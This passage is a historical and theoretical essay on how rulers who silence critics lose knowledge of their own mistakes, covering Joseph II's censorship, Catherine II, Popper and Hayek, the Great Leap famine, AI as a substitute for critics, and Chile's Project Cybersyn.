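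Some of the leading reformers approved of all this. Joseph von Sonnenfels, a professor and former censor who had campaigned against torture, argued in 1786 for keeping informers and espionage. He wrote that a country is internally secure only when "the state had nothing to fear from its citizens". He blamed rebellious writings and printed sermons for the English Revolution and for the revolt of the Catholic League in France. No amount of surveillance can establish that a state has nothing to fear, so police following his standard would never know when to stop.

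Historians disagree about how bad the secret police were. A review of Derek Beales's biography *Joseph II* from London's School of Slavonic and East European Studies quotes his judgment that seven secret detentions without trial in 1788 and 1789 were "hardly draconian". In *Derek Beales* (2011), a review of the same biography, the Austrian historian Ernst Wangermann objects that Beales stresses the small number of prisoners and ignores that Joseph had freed the police ministry from all control by the courts.

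Beales is right about the extent of the repression, and seven people is a small number for a monarchy with millions of subjects. But Wangermann's point explains the drift better, because a police force outside the law can become much harsher without any change in the law. This soon happened. Leopold II tried to correct the problem, but the correction did not outlast him, and in 1793 his son Francis II recalled Pergen to run a centralized police force against suspected revolutionaries. The title of Paul Bernard's 1991 biography of Pergen, *From the Enlightenment to the Police State*, describes the same path.

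Joseph's police did more than instill fear, however. Schembor found that officers were repeatedly instructed to stay on good terms with the population. The police also checked that traders did not overcharge at the market.

Joseph sent out the secret instruction in 1786, before he freed Vienna's printers from prior approval in 1787, which also complicates the story that he first freed the press and then policed it. He may have felt able to relax one kind of control because he had another. He may also have wanted to save money, since the number of censors fell from nine to six in these years. I know of no document that establishes his motives.

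### Wucherer and the return of censorship

Georg Philipp Wucherer was a Vienna bookseller who had printed radical opposition writing since 1784. An informant from Weimar identified him as the local head of the German Union, a secret society that Karl Friedrich Bahrdt had founded to help radical authors correspond. The police decided to shut Wucherer down, but Austrian law punished only the sale of banned books inside the country. Booksellers could legally print and own them, for instance to sell them abroad.

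An agent posing as a Hungarian gentleman therefore persuaded Wucherer to sell him a banned pamphlet that set reason against the supernatural. The legal penalty was a fine of 50 guilders. The police arrested Wucherer, searched his premises and found many more forbidden books, which he was entitled to own. The emperor then had him fined 1,000 ducats, over eighty times the legal penalty, since a ducat was worth more than four guilders. The authorities also destroyed his stock, dissolved his company and expelled him and his family from the country.

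Throughout these years, other booksellers in Vienna repeatedly broke the same rule by ordering forbidden French books from Switzerland, mostly pornography and materialist philosophy. Unlike them, Wucherer published political opposition and apparently belonged to an organization. The entrapment looks like an attempt to break up a network, using the book law because it was convenient.

Bachleitner thinks the Wucherer affair indirectly brought back prior censorship. Joseph had already taxed newspapers and pamphlets in 1789 to limit their circulation, at half a kreuzer per copy for newspapers and one kreuzer for pamphlets. On November 24, 1789, he again required approval before printing. A patent of January 20, 1790, singled out works capable of undermining religion, morality and "all societal order". Anyone who printed such a work without permission and sent it abroad risked corporal punishment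 on top of the usual fine.

The number of known bans also rose, from 37 in 1788 to 54 in 1789, based on monthly lists that survive for eight months of each year, but it remained far below the level under Maria Theresa. When Joseph died a month after the patent, he had withdrawn much of the freedom he had granted to printers, though readers kept nearly all of theirs.

### The revolts in the Netherlands and Hungary

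Joseph faced much more dangerous opposition from the estates than from the pamphleteers he argued with in Vienna. The estates were provincial assemblies, dominated by nobles and higher clergy, that traditionally approved taxes and defended local privileges. Joseph once told them, "I do not need your consent for doing good". He wanted one rational system of administration for all his lands and regarded their separate constitutions as obstacles to it.

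Joseph II had already angered Catholics in the Austrian Netherlands by closing monasteries and putting the training of priests under state control. In January 1787 he replaced the old courts and provincial administration with a uniform system. The estates of Brabant, the leading province, refused to grant taxes and appealed to the Joyous Entry, a medieval charter that let subjects withhold obedience from a duke who broke its terms. While Joseph was visiting the Crimea, his chancellor, Kaunitz, tried to calm the province with concessions. Scott reports that the emperor's reaction "bordered on the hysterical".

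Joseph dropped part of the plan but kept pressing the rest. In June 1789 he declared the Joyous Entry void and abolished the estates of Brabant. Exiles raised an army, which defeated his troops in October. In late November, within days of the return of prior censorship in Vienna, his minister in Brussels restored the charter, but it was too late. The Austrians left Brussels in December. Joseph complained before his death that a rabble had driven him out and disgraced him in front of the whole world.

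The rebels, whose leaders included abbots, mostly wanted their old privileges back and were not defending free criticism in general. After the victory, the conservative party turned on its democratic allies and forced many of them into exile. Austria regained the country at the end of 1790.

Hungary came close to revolt. Joseph refused to be crowned there, moved the holy crown to Vienna, made German the language of administration and tried to conscript and tax a nobility that had been exempt. The council that governed the kingdom for him received 54,000 instructions in 1786, up from about 10,000 a year under Maria Theresa. When the Turkish war brought demands for recruits and supplies, the county nobles refused to cooperate. On January 28, 1790, Joseph revoked all his Hungarian reforms except religious toleration, the new parishes and the abolition of personal serfdom.

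The reform that mattered most to peasants, a tax and serfdom patent for the central provinces, did not survive either. Joseph issued it in February 1789, to take effect in November. It let peasants keep about 70 percent of what they produced, with about 12 percent going to the state and 18 percent to the lord in place of unpaid labor. Count Chotek, the Bohemian chancellor and something of a friend of the emperor, wrote a withering critique and resigned, but Joseph went ahead. Leopold repealed the patent in 1790 as part of a shift toward negotiating with the estates. Religious toleration and many of the new parishes and schools lasted.

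### Why Joseph turned back

Joseph's war against the Ottoman Empire is one possible cause, since wars raise taxes and make governments less willing to hear criticism, whatever they believe about welfare. Axtmann (1990), in *Geopolitics and internal power structures*, argues more generally that foreign conflict intensified the struggles inside the monarchy and that one cannot understand its police without it. But Joseph didn't join Russia in the war until February 1788, while the secret instruction dates from 1786 and the Brabant estates were already refusing taxes in 1787. The first campaign went badly, but military setbacks don't explain the return of censorship either, because by November 1789 the Austrians were winning and had just captured Belgrade.

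The war was also partly Joseph's choice. Wangermann points out that Joseph's treaty with Catherine II of Russia committed him only to match the forces she mobilized, but he sent everything he had.

Fear of revolution is a better explanation for the censorship. The Bastille had fallen in July 1789, Joseph was losing Brabant, and the patent of January 1790 referred to works that could dissolve the ties of all states. Wucherer's alleged secret society fits the same fear. Any monarch in Europe might have reacted the same way, with or without a welfare objective. But fear of revolution cannot explain the policing of discontent three years before the Bastille fell.

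The privileged orders also had their own reasons to resist. Landlords stood to lose labor and income, and abbots their abbeys. According to The New York Review of Books, anger among the noble estates and in the regions brought Joseph down. On this view, he was more a reformer defeated by powerful interests than a benevolent ruler who silenced helpful critics.

There is a lot of truth in this. Free criticism also did not always favor the weak. Joseph lifted many of the restrictions on Jews, but Scott notes that the relaxed censorship made it easier to publish attacks on them. Still, people with selfish motives can be right about the facts. Joseph's officials often discovered practical problems only after he had announced a reform, because he had consulted few people. By treating the nobles' self-interest as a reason not to listen, he made the same mistake as Le Mercier, who assumed anyone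 who still disagreed was either ignorant or selfish.

Joseph reformed from above, and he was willing to hear about problems in carrying out a policy but rarely about objections to the policy itself. The London review quotes one of his advisers, Baron Kressel, who said that after an announcement one could only "bring up one by one the difficulties". Joseph also accepted thousands of petitions from ordinary people, in Vienna and on his travels, and Scott says that he valued them as a check on his officials. Petitioners told him that a clerk was cheating or that an order had not arrived, which he found useful, but he had no use for the estates' objection that he had no right to give the order.

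Historians explain Joseph II's failures differently. T. C. W. Blanning's *Joseph II* (1994) presents him as a modernizer who failed to build a modern state, which makes his conflict with old provincial privileges seem hard to avoid. Beales puts more weight on Joseph's personality and methods. He calls the clash of 1787 "a battle between two irreconcilable approaches to government", one that reforms piecemeal by consent and one that imposes uniform solutions. Wangermann says that Joseph failed, to the extent he did, because he thought he was the only impartial person in his realm and did not need people's consent to act in their interest. Beales criticizes Wangermann for focusing so narrowly on Vienna and domestic affairs that he fails to grasp the emperor's wider problems.

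I find Wangermann's explanation convincing for the estates and less so for the press. Joseph treated the estates as an obstacle from the beginning and abolished those of Brabant when they blocked his plans, while insisting that he was doing good, which is a fairly pure example of the drift. But there is little evidence that he ever considered pamphlets a waste of time. He tolerated them, including the hostile ones, until he became afraid of revolution. The causes are hard to separate further because the tax reform, the loss of Brabant and the news from France all came within a few months.

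### Struensee and Catherine II

Johann Friedrich Struensee, a German doctor, gained control of Denmark in 1770 by winning the trust of its mentally ill king, Christian VII. In September 1770, as one of his first acts, he abolished censorship completely, which no other European state had done. He then issued more than a thousand orders in under a year. Danish writers used their new freedom to attack him in pamphlets, especially over his affair with the queen. In October 1771 he made authors answerable in court for what they published, and printers liable if they could not name the author. Many free countries would accept this mild restriction today, and Struensee never restored prior censorship, even though the pamphlets were helping to destroy him. Rivals at court arrested him in January 1772 and executed him in April, and the new government soon let the police fine printers. Struensee tightened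 the rules when the criticism became personal, as a ruler protecting his own power would do. But he may also have believed that his reforms depended on him, and he would have been right, because his successors reversed most of them.

In her Instruction of 1767, written to guide an assembly that was supposed to draft new laws, Catherine II of Russia borrowed heavily from Montesquieu. She argued that words alone should not count as treason and warned that punishing writers too severely breeds ignorance. In 1783 she let private individuals open printing presses, though the police had to check what they printed. Alexander Radishchev used a press in his own house to publish *A Journey from St. Petersburg to Moscow*, an attack on serfdom and autocracy, in 1790. The police had approved it, apparently without reading it closely. Catherine read it carefully and called the author a rebel worse than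 Pugachev, who had led a huge peasant uprising in the 1770s. A court sentenced Radishchev to death, which she reduced to ten years in Siberia. In 1792 she sentenced Nikolai Novikov, the country's leading private publisher and a Freemason, to fifteen years in a fortress without a trial. She closed the private presses in 1796, shortly before she died. The French Revolution and the memory of Pugachev explain her reaction to Radishchev better than impatience for the general good does, because she had given up on changing serfdom long before and he had not delayed any reform of hers.

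In all three countries the ruler granted press freedom by decree, and no court or assembly could stop him from taking it back. All three rulers tightened control while still claiming to govern for their subjects' benefit, and none had treated free criticism as a limit on how they pursued that benefit.

The middle stage of the drift, in which a ruler comes to see dissent as inefficiency, is much less common. It is clear in Joseph's treatment of the estates, but I see little sign of it in Struensee's short rule and none in Catherine's punishment of Radishchev. The three also differed in severity. Struensee, who had the weakest hold on power, was the mildest and left authors to the courts. Joseph brought back prior approval and ruined a bookseller, and Catherine imprisoned or exiled writers for years.

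## Why a ruler who silences critics loses sight of its mistakes

When Joseph II and Catherine II tightened control over writers, they cut themselves off from people who could have told them what their policies were doing. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, made a general argument about this problem during the Second World War. It appears in chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), in *The Poverty of Historicism*, and in a 1940 lecture reproduced in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022). If Popper is right, even a planner that cares only about welfare has a practical reason to protect its critics.

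### Popper's argument

Popper criticized the "Utopian engineer", a ruler who wants to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Rebuilding on that scale disrupts many people's lives for years, and they complain. If the ruler stopped for every complaint, the work would never end, so suppressing unreasonable objections becomes part of the job. Popper thought that such a ruler would always end up suppressing reasonable criticism too. Without complaints, the ruler can hardly find out whether his measures do what he intended. Popper explicitly applied this argument even to benevolent dictators.

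He preferred "piecemeal" reform, which changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts. If a small reform fails, it does less damage, and people can more easily tell what went wrong.

Modest plans cause hardship, as sweeping ones do. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, gives the example of London's Elizabeth line, a railway that opened in 2022, fourteen years after Parliament approved it. He points out that every society has projects that inconvenience some people and benefit others. It is also hard to tell Utopian plans from piecemeal ones. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that Popper's narrow idea of scientific rationality cannot support the distinction. Popper had trouble applying it himself, and at first classed the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl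 Popper*. The size of a plan probably matters less than how much the ruler would lose by abandoning it. Popper gave a related warning that rulers grow attached to a blueprint for which people have already made great sacrifices.

People harmed by a policy complain only if they dare to, and the worst-off may be too frightened or too weak to speak up. This is a flaw in the argument as Popper stated it, but it strengthens his conclusion, because the planner then hears least from the places where the policy does the most harm.

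The weakest step in Popper's argument is the claim that a planner must suppress complaints in order to continue. Elected governments routinely listen to a homeowner, disagree, pay compensation and build the railway anyway. The argument therefore needs another reason why a ruler would move from overruling critics to silencing them. One reason is that the ruler has to decide which objections are reasonable, and someone who is sure of the plan will tend to judge them by whether they fit it. Le Mercier, for example, treated disagreement as ignorance or self-interest.

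Popper also exaggerated how little a ruler can learn without critics. A ruler can still use harvest statistics, inspectors and secret police reports like those that Pergen's officers gathered for Joseph II. But most of this information comes from subordinates, whose careers may depend on what they report. It may also be a *proxy measure*, a number used in place of what one cares about, which can improve while the real thing gets worse. Alexander retells a Soviet example from 1957, when Nikita Khrushchev asked why sofas kept getting bigger and why chandeliers were so heavy that they might pull out of the ceiling. People who lived with the chandeliers could have explained the problem, but the planners had been judging success by how much raw material the factories used.

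Alexander's best objection is that Popper showed only that planners lacked the necessary knowledge in 1945, not that nobody could ever obtain it. But he largely concedes Popper's point, because the Soviet Union spent decades trying to obtain that knowledge and failed. A planner with much better data might still succeed.

### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which trucks will travel half empty this week, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a late delivery. A planning office cannot collect all this knowledge, because it changes too quickly and people often cannot put it into words. Prices convey some of it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, even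 though most never hear about the mine.

Hayek's planner fails even if every citizen is honest, unafraid and eager to help, whereas Popper's can fail over a problem that is easy to explain, because people are afraid to mention it or he refuses to listen. Hayek's remedy is to leave the decision to the person who has the knowledge, while Popper's is to let that person criticize whoever makes the decision. A market economy with a censored press would therefore deal with much of Hayek's problem but little of Popper's.

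Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that a ruler can easily centralize power but not the knowledge scattered across many minds. A ruler who cannot find out what people think may try to make them all think alike, using schools and propaganda. People then have even less opportunity to say what they really think, so the ruler loses knowledge while gaining power.

### How confidence grows without evidence

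The water-supply example took the planner's confidence as given, but suppressing criticism can raise it over repeated decisions. Suppose a ruler introduces many policies and 60 percent of them succeed (again an invented figure). The ruler counts a policy as a success unless someone reports that it failed.

| | Critics may speak | Critics are silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that really succeed | 60% | 60% |
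| Failures that the ruler hears about | 90% | 20% |
| Policies that appear to succeed | 64% | 92% |
| Chance of hearing about no failure in ten policies | 1% | 43% |

The water planner banned the opponents' meetings once its confidence passed about 85.5 percent. Suppose two equally competent rulers use their apparent success rates in the same way to choose their next policy. The one that begins by tolerating critics sees 64 percent, which is below the threshold, and goes on tolerating them, while the one that begins by silencing them sees 92 percent and goes on silencing them. Each thinks the evidence supports what it already does.

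A ruler can correct for unreported failures only if it knows what share of failures gets reported. If it knows the share is one in five, it can infer from eight reported failures in a hundred policies that about forty failed. But officials who hide failures have good reason to hide the reporting rate too. The ruler also never finds out which mistakes the silenced critics would have caught, so if it has a low opinion of them, it sees no evidence to the contrary.

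Some failures are too big for a ruler to miss, such as Joseph II's loss of Brabant. The cycle can therefore end without free criticism, but often only after a disaster.

### The Great Leap famine

China's Great Leap Forward is the worst example. In 1957, Mao Zedong invited people to criticize the Communist Party and then turned on those who did. The party punished about 550,000 people as "rightists". The next year, the government merged farms into huge communes and promised enormous increases in grain and steel. Local officials, who had just seen what happened to critics, competed to report record harvests.

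China's government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to 170 million tonnes, yet the state took about 40 percent of it, up from about a quarter in 1957, and exported more than four million tonnes of grain. The economist Amartya Sen writes in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that as the famine approached its peak, Chinese leaders believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

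Some people did try to warn the leadership. In July 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the exaggerated reports and the waste. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a new campaign that punished more than three million party members and officials. Most of the deaths came afterwards. In the prefecture of Xinyang, where about a million people died, officials had the post office hold back more than 12,000 letters, according to the journalist Yang Jisheng's *Tombstone* (2012).

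Mao was only partly deceived, though. In April 1959 he wrote to local officials, urging them to report honestly and blaming many of the lies on pressure from above. Three months later he purged Peng for saying much the same thing. After that, another request for honesty was unlikely to have much effect.

Later research also shows that ignorance at the top was only part of the cause. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. The alternates took about 3 percent more of the harvest in excess procurement, and the death rate in their provinces was about 1.1 per thousand higher. These leaders had a career reason to take grain whether or not they believed the harvest reports.

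Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that the countryside as a whole kept enough food to have avoided a severe famine if it had been shared evenly. Unusually, more people died in regions that produced more food per person. Meng and colleagues attribute this to quotas that took larger shares from productive regions and could not adjust when a harvest failed. This is closer to Hayek's problem than to Popper's, because people can starve under a rigid quota even when their officials report honestly. But someone free to object might have got the quota changed.

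Sen argues that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press, because newspapers report hunger and elections give the government a reason to act on it. He quotes a 1962 speech in which Mao told party officials that without democracy the leadership could not understand what was happening at lower levels. Sen points out that Mao was defending democracy only as a source of information.

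Critics dispute how far Sen's claim reaches. In *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), Olivier Rubin offers Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as counterexamples. Whether they refute Sen depends on what counts as a major famine, since far fewer people died in these crises than in China. Alex de Waal argues in *Famine Crimes* (1997) that a free press and elections prevent famine only if people make it a political issue that can bring a government down. Newspapers also report sudden disasters much more readily than permanent ones, and Sen himself stressed, with Jean Drèze, that India's free press did much less about ordinary malnutrition, which over time killed more Indians than the famine killed Chinese.

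Comparing regions within one democracy avoids some of these problems. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess studied sixteen Indian states from 1958 to 1992. When crops failed or floods came, states where more people read newspapers gave out more food and relief. Newspaper readers may differ from other voters in ways the study could not measure, but the result supports Sen's account of famine prevention.

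### Criticism that dictators permit

A dictator who silences all his critics loses information about his government's mistakes, so he has reason to let some of them speak, and many dictators do. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin modeled this choice in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). Free media help the dictator learn which officials do bad work, so he can reward and punish them accurately. But they also help citizens learn how bad the government is and coordinate against it. A dictator with plenty of oil can rely on oil revenue even if his officials are incompetent, so he gains less from a free press and allows less of it.

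They tested this by comparing each of many countries with itself over time, so that lasting differences in culture or history would not distort the result. Media were less free where oil wealth was greater, and the relationship was especially strong in countries that were not democracies. The finding implies that a ruler who can use AI to check every official's work, like a ruler with oil wealth, has less need for newspapers to monitor officials.

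China's internet censors seem to have made a similar distinction. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. The censors removed about 13 percent. They often left up harsh criticism of leaders and policies, but removed posts connected with protests or other collective action, including posts that supported the government.

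The researchers then ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They wrote posts, assigned them at random to accounts on 100 sites, and watched what the censors did with 1,200 submissions. Again, censorship depended on the topic's potential for collective action, not on whether a post criticized the government. Because the researchers controlled the content, the experiment gives much stronger evidence than the first study that the censors were responding to collective action itself.

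Both studies describe China before the party tightened its control of the internet later in the decade. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) found that much of the tolerated criticism came in response to official requests for comments on policy. Censors were harsher on other criticism.

Even with that correction, the Chinese evidence counts against Popper's claim that a planner always suppresses reasonable criticism along with the rest. A government can allow individual complaints while suppressing collective action. It then learns that a local official is corrupt, much as Joseph II learned from petitions, but nobody can make it respond. It also learns less than it thinks, because a censor who keeps people apart cannot easily tell whether a thousand people who complain separately don't care enough to do more or are ready to march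 as soon as they discover each other.

### Why fear looks like consent

*Preference falsification* means saying in public what one does not believe, because the truth is risky to say. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term and used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he assumed that each person will openly join the opposition once enough others have, and that the number needed varies from person to person.

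His example has ten people. The first opposes the government and the tenth supports it, whatever anyone else does. The second and third will join the opposition when 20 percent of the population openly opposes the government, the fourth at 30 percent, and so on up to the ninth at 80 percent. The first person is only 10 percent of the population, so nobody joins and the country looks calm. But if the second person becomes slightly angrier and is willing to join at 10 percent, that person joins, then the third, then the fourth, and so on until open opposition reaches 90 percent.

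Until then, the two societies look exactly alike from outside. A police service that recorded every public word and action would find one dissident in each. Even the citizens may not know how close they are to a revolution. Kuran cites a survey in East Germany after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76 percent said the revolution had completely surprised them and only 5 percent said they had expected it.

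Surveillance can make it even harder for a ruler to learn what people think, because people who know they are being watched have more reason to pretend. People may also hide their views in polls. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) compared direct questions with list experiments. In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Only some of the lists include a sensitive statement, so researchers can estimate how many people agree with it without knowing any individual's answer. Support for the Communist Party was above 90 percent when researchers asked directly and between 50 and 70 percent in the list experiments.

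Fear does not explain every high approval rating. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues used the same method in Russia and estimated Vladimir Putin's support in early 2015 at about 80 percent, only somewhat below what people told pollsters directly. Some authoritarian rulers are popular, but the more dangerous a ruler makes disagreement, the harder it is for him to know whether he is one of them.

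### Can AI replace critics as a source of information?

The best reply to Popper and Hayek is that a sufficiently capable AI could find a planner's mistakes without anyone complaining. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) provide much of the theory in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local know-how into data that a central office can copy, and by letting that office process far more data than any group of people could. They discuss firms and economic decisions, so applying their argument to a government's critics extends it.

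Their model compares a headquarters that owns everything with local managers who own their own shops. If the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred, local ownership always produces more. If it can, headquarters has the advantage of coordination. Let *λ* be how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes under central coordination, and *α* the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could achieve alone. With *N* managers, of whom headquarters can keep track of *K*, central ownership is sure to produce more when

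*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Suppose there are 100 managers and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can follow only 50 of them, coordination has to multiply productivity by about 2.4 to guarantee that central ownership wins. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has grown from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. This growth fits the theory, although mergers and other causes also contributed.

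An AI planner could have helped a great deal in 1959. Satellite images would have shown how much grain was standing in the fields, whatever officials reported, and a system with no career to protect would have had less reason to flatter Mao. Good sensors can track physical facts such as crops, floods and infections better than critics can. They would also weaken the self-confirming cycle described above, because the planner would learn about failures that nobody dared to report.

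Sensors measure opinions less well, because repression changes what people say. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who calls this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Using Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI censors were less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression, because people had hidden the material the AI needed to learn from. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), giving the model much more of the same censored data hardly helped. Yang also argues that better algorithms and more computing power are not enough to solve the problem.

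The experiment measured how well an AI recognizes forbidden speech, not how well it judges whether a policy works, but both tasks depend on people revealing what they think. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese internet users inventing puns, euphemisms and cultural references to get past the filters, so the language the algorithms must detect keeps changing. Trivedi and colleagues expect something similar wherever a powerful system relies on past patterns of behavior. The more the system exploits a pattern, the more reason people have to change it. If a planner treated cheerful posts as a sign of welfare, people would soon learn to write them even when they were unhappy.

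An autocracy can get around Yang's dilemma by using data from places where people speak more freely. The model's accuracy improved significantly when it also received posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter. According to the Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* page, which summarizes an article of his, this gives autocracies the advantage, because they can collect data from democracies while democracies absorb data distorted by repression. But the solution depends on a free society existing somewhere else, so it would not be available to an AI that governed the whole world and suppressed dissent everywhere.

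AI cannot detect an objection that people never get the chance to form, even if it becomes able to infer many of their wishes from what they buy, how they sleep and where they go. Daron Acemoglu (2023), in a column reprinted by Addis Fortune (2026), stresses that Hayek cared about how people create information as well as how they use it. Someone may have no opinion about a reservoir until they have talked to neighbors, attended a hearing and heard an engineer explain it. If the planner bans the hearing, the objection that would have come out of it never exists. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also suspect that machines may never learn human preferences perfectly, though they expect the remaining human advantages to shrink.

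Even an AI that detected every effect of a policy would have to decide which effects were mistakes. Suppose it moves a village to make room for a dam, and a year later the villagers are healthier, richer and living in better houses, but some are still grieving because the water covers their parents' graves. Measuring exactly how many grieve and how deeply would not settle whether the plan was wrong or the grief was acceptable given the benefits.

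*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) treats disagreement as a way for a society to detect errors that no single point of view can detect, since people differ in what they regard as an error. One person sees a safety problem where another sees a violation of rights. The paper offers a theory, not an experiment, and it does not follow that every objection reveals something important. Cornelissen finds a related gap in Popper's method of trial and error, which explains how to choose the means to an end but not how to choose the end.

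A planner could ask people which losses they consider unacceptable and adjust its welfare objective to fit, which would be better than guessing. But it would learn the truth only if people could safely say that the planner itself was a mistake.

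## Cybernetic planning in Chile and the Soviet Union

In late 1971, Chile's government began building a system to alert it within a day if a factory was in trouble, whether or not anybody complained. Soviet engineers had already proposed a far bigger network with a similar purpose. Both plans drew on feedback control, the method engineers use to keep a ship on course or a boiler at the right pressure.

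### How feedback control works

A simple thermostat only switches the heating on or off, but many controllers make a correction that grows with the error, the gap between measurement and target. Suppose (with invented figures) that a state bakery has a target of 100 tonnes of bread a day, and a strike cuts output by 20 tonnes. For each tonne still missing, the manager hires enough temporary workers to bake *k* tonnes. The remaining shortfall *e* is therefore 20 − *ke*, which gives

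*e* = 20/(1 + *k*)

If *k* is 1, the bakery ends up 10 tonnes short. If *k* is 9, temporary workers bake 18 tonnes a day and the bakery is only 2 tonnes short, so an official who sees only the output figure could miss the strike.

In control theory, the strike is a disturbance, and the manager did well to cancel its effect on output. He could also have arrested the strike leaders or raised wages. If he measures only output, the best option is the one that costs least. He cannot conclude from this calculation that 100 tonnes is the wrong target, even if the workers walked out because it forces them to work nights. Somebody outside the loop has to change the target. In a heated house, that is whoever sets the thermostat. In a country, it may be voters, a court or a union with the power to bargain. If the strikers have no such way to get the target changed, the planner treats their strike only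 as a disturbance.

*Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (Espejo, 2022) restates the law of requisite variety, the British cybernetician Ross Ashby's result on how many responses a controller needs. The number of possible outcomes is at least the number of possible disturbances divided by the number of responses. If 12 things can go wrong and a manager has three responses, he faces at least four possible outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, he needs 12 responses or must cut the disturbances to three.

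He can cut them by letting people sort out problems among themselves, which Espejo recommends, or by forbidding most of what might upset the plan. Espejo writes that managers often choose coercion, and that the Soviet system did. But the manager could also decide that all four outcomes are acceptable, which amounts to changing the target. Ashby's law does not favor any of these solutions. (Chinese scientists later applied control theory to births, where the disturbances were families who wanted more children.)

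### The parts of Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende narrowly won Chile's presidency in 1970, promising to bring in socialism by constitutional means. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies, and was struggling to run them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, CORFO, turned to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who modeled organizations on the human nervous system. In Beer's theory, lower levels of an organization handle routine work on their own, and higher levels step in only when something goes seriously wrong. Beer explained the proposed system to Allende in November 1971. According to Beer, Allende insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic" (Medina 2006, *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*).

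The project, called Cybersyn, had four parts. The first was a network of telex machines, which factories used to send typed reports to CORFO once a day. Chile had only about fifty computers, and the team could get time on just one, so all the figures went to that mainframe.

The second part, a program called Cyberstride, looked for unusual changes in those figures. Engineers visited each factory, charted its operations, chose which quantities to track, such as raw materials and energy, and set a normal range for each one. If a figure looked odd, the program estimated whether it was a blip, a permanent jump or the start of a trend, so that managers could act before a crisis.

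One of the figures was the share of employees absent that day. Medina reports that the team treated it as a measure of "social unease". If 60 of a factory's 500 workers are absent, the figure is 12 percent, whether they have the flu, missed the bus or are protesting against the manager. The figure could alert the government to a problem it might otherwise have overlooked, but it didn't show what the workers wanted.

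The third part was an economic model, CHECO, which was supposed to let officials try out policies on a simulated economy, but it never got past the experimental stage. The fourth was the operations room in Santiago, famous from photographs. It had seven fiberglass chairs with buttons in the armrests that called up charts on the walls. The screens looked advanced, but they showed slides that graphic designers had drawn by hand, projected from behind the wall, according to an excerpt from Medina's book on the project, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012). Allende tried one of the chairs on December 30, 1972, but the room remained a prototype.

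By May 1973, the team had connected about 27 percent of the nationalized enterprises to some degree. These firms brought in half of the sector's revenue.

### Beer's safeguards

Beer wanted to keep the government from meddling in every factory, so a warning was supposed to go first to the factory's manager alone, who had a set time to solve the problem. If he didn't solve it in time, the warning went to the committee for that industry, and then to CORFO's management. Engineers worked out how much time each factory should get, a process Beer called "designing freedom".

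This protection was real but conditional. A factory could run itself as long as its figures stayed within the normal range or returned to it by a deadline, and people outside the factory approved both the range and the deadline. Beer also accepted that an organization must sometimes sacrifice one division's needs to those of others, and he thought only the top level could settle such conflicts. Joseph II had similarly granted writers freedom while keeping the power to decide when it had gone too far.

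In practice, the factories did not get their head start, though accounts differ on whether they were warned at all. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent its results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the factory managers. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), an online notebook entry about Medina's book, quotes a different account from the book, in which staff alerted the factory, the telex room and Raúl Espejo, the project's director, "all at the same time".

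Medina remarks that someone from the telex room might have removed this safeguard just by walking down the hall. The rule depended on staff choosing to wait, and they worked in a government that was desperate to raise production. They might have bypassed it without wanting to take power from the factories. Results often came back too late to prevent anything, so telling everyone at once would have been a natural way to save time.

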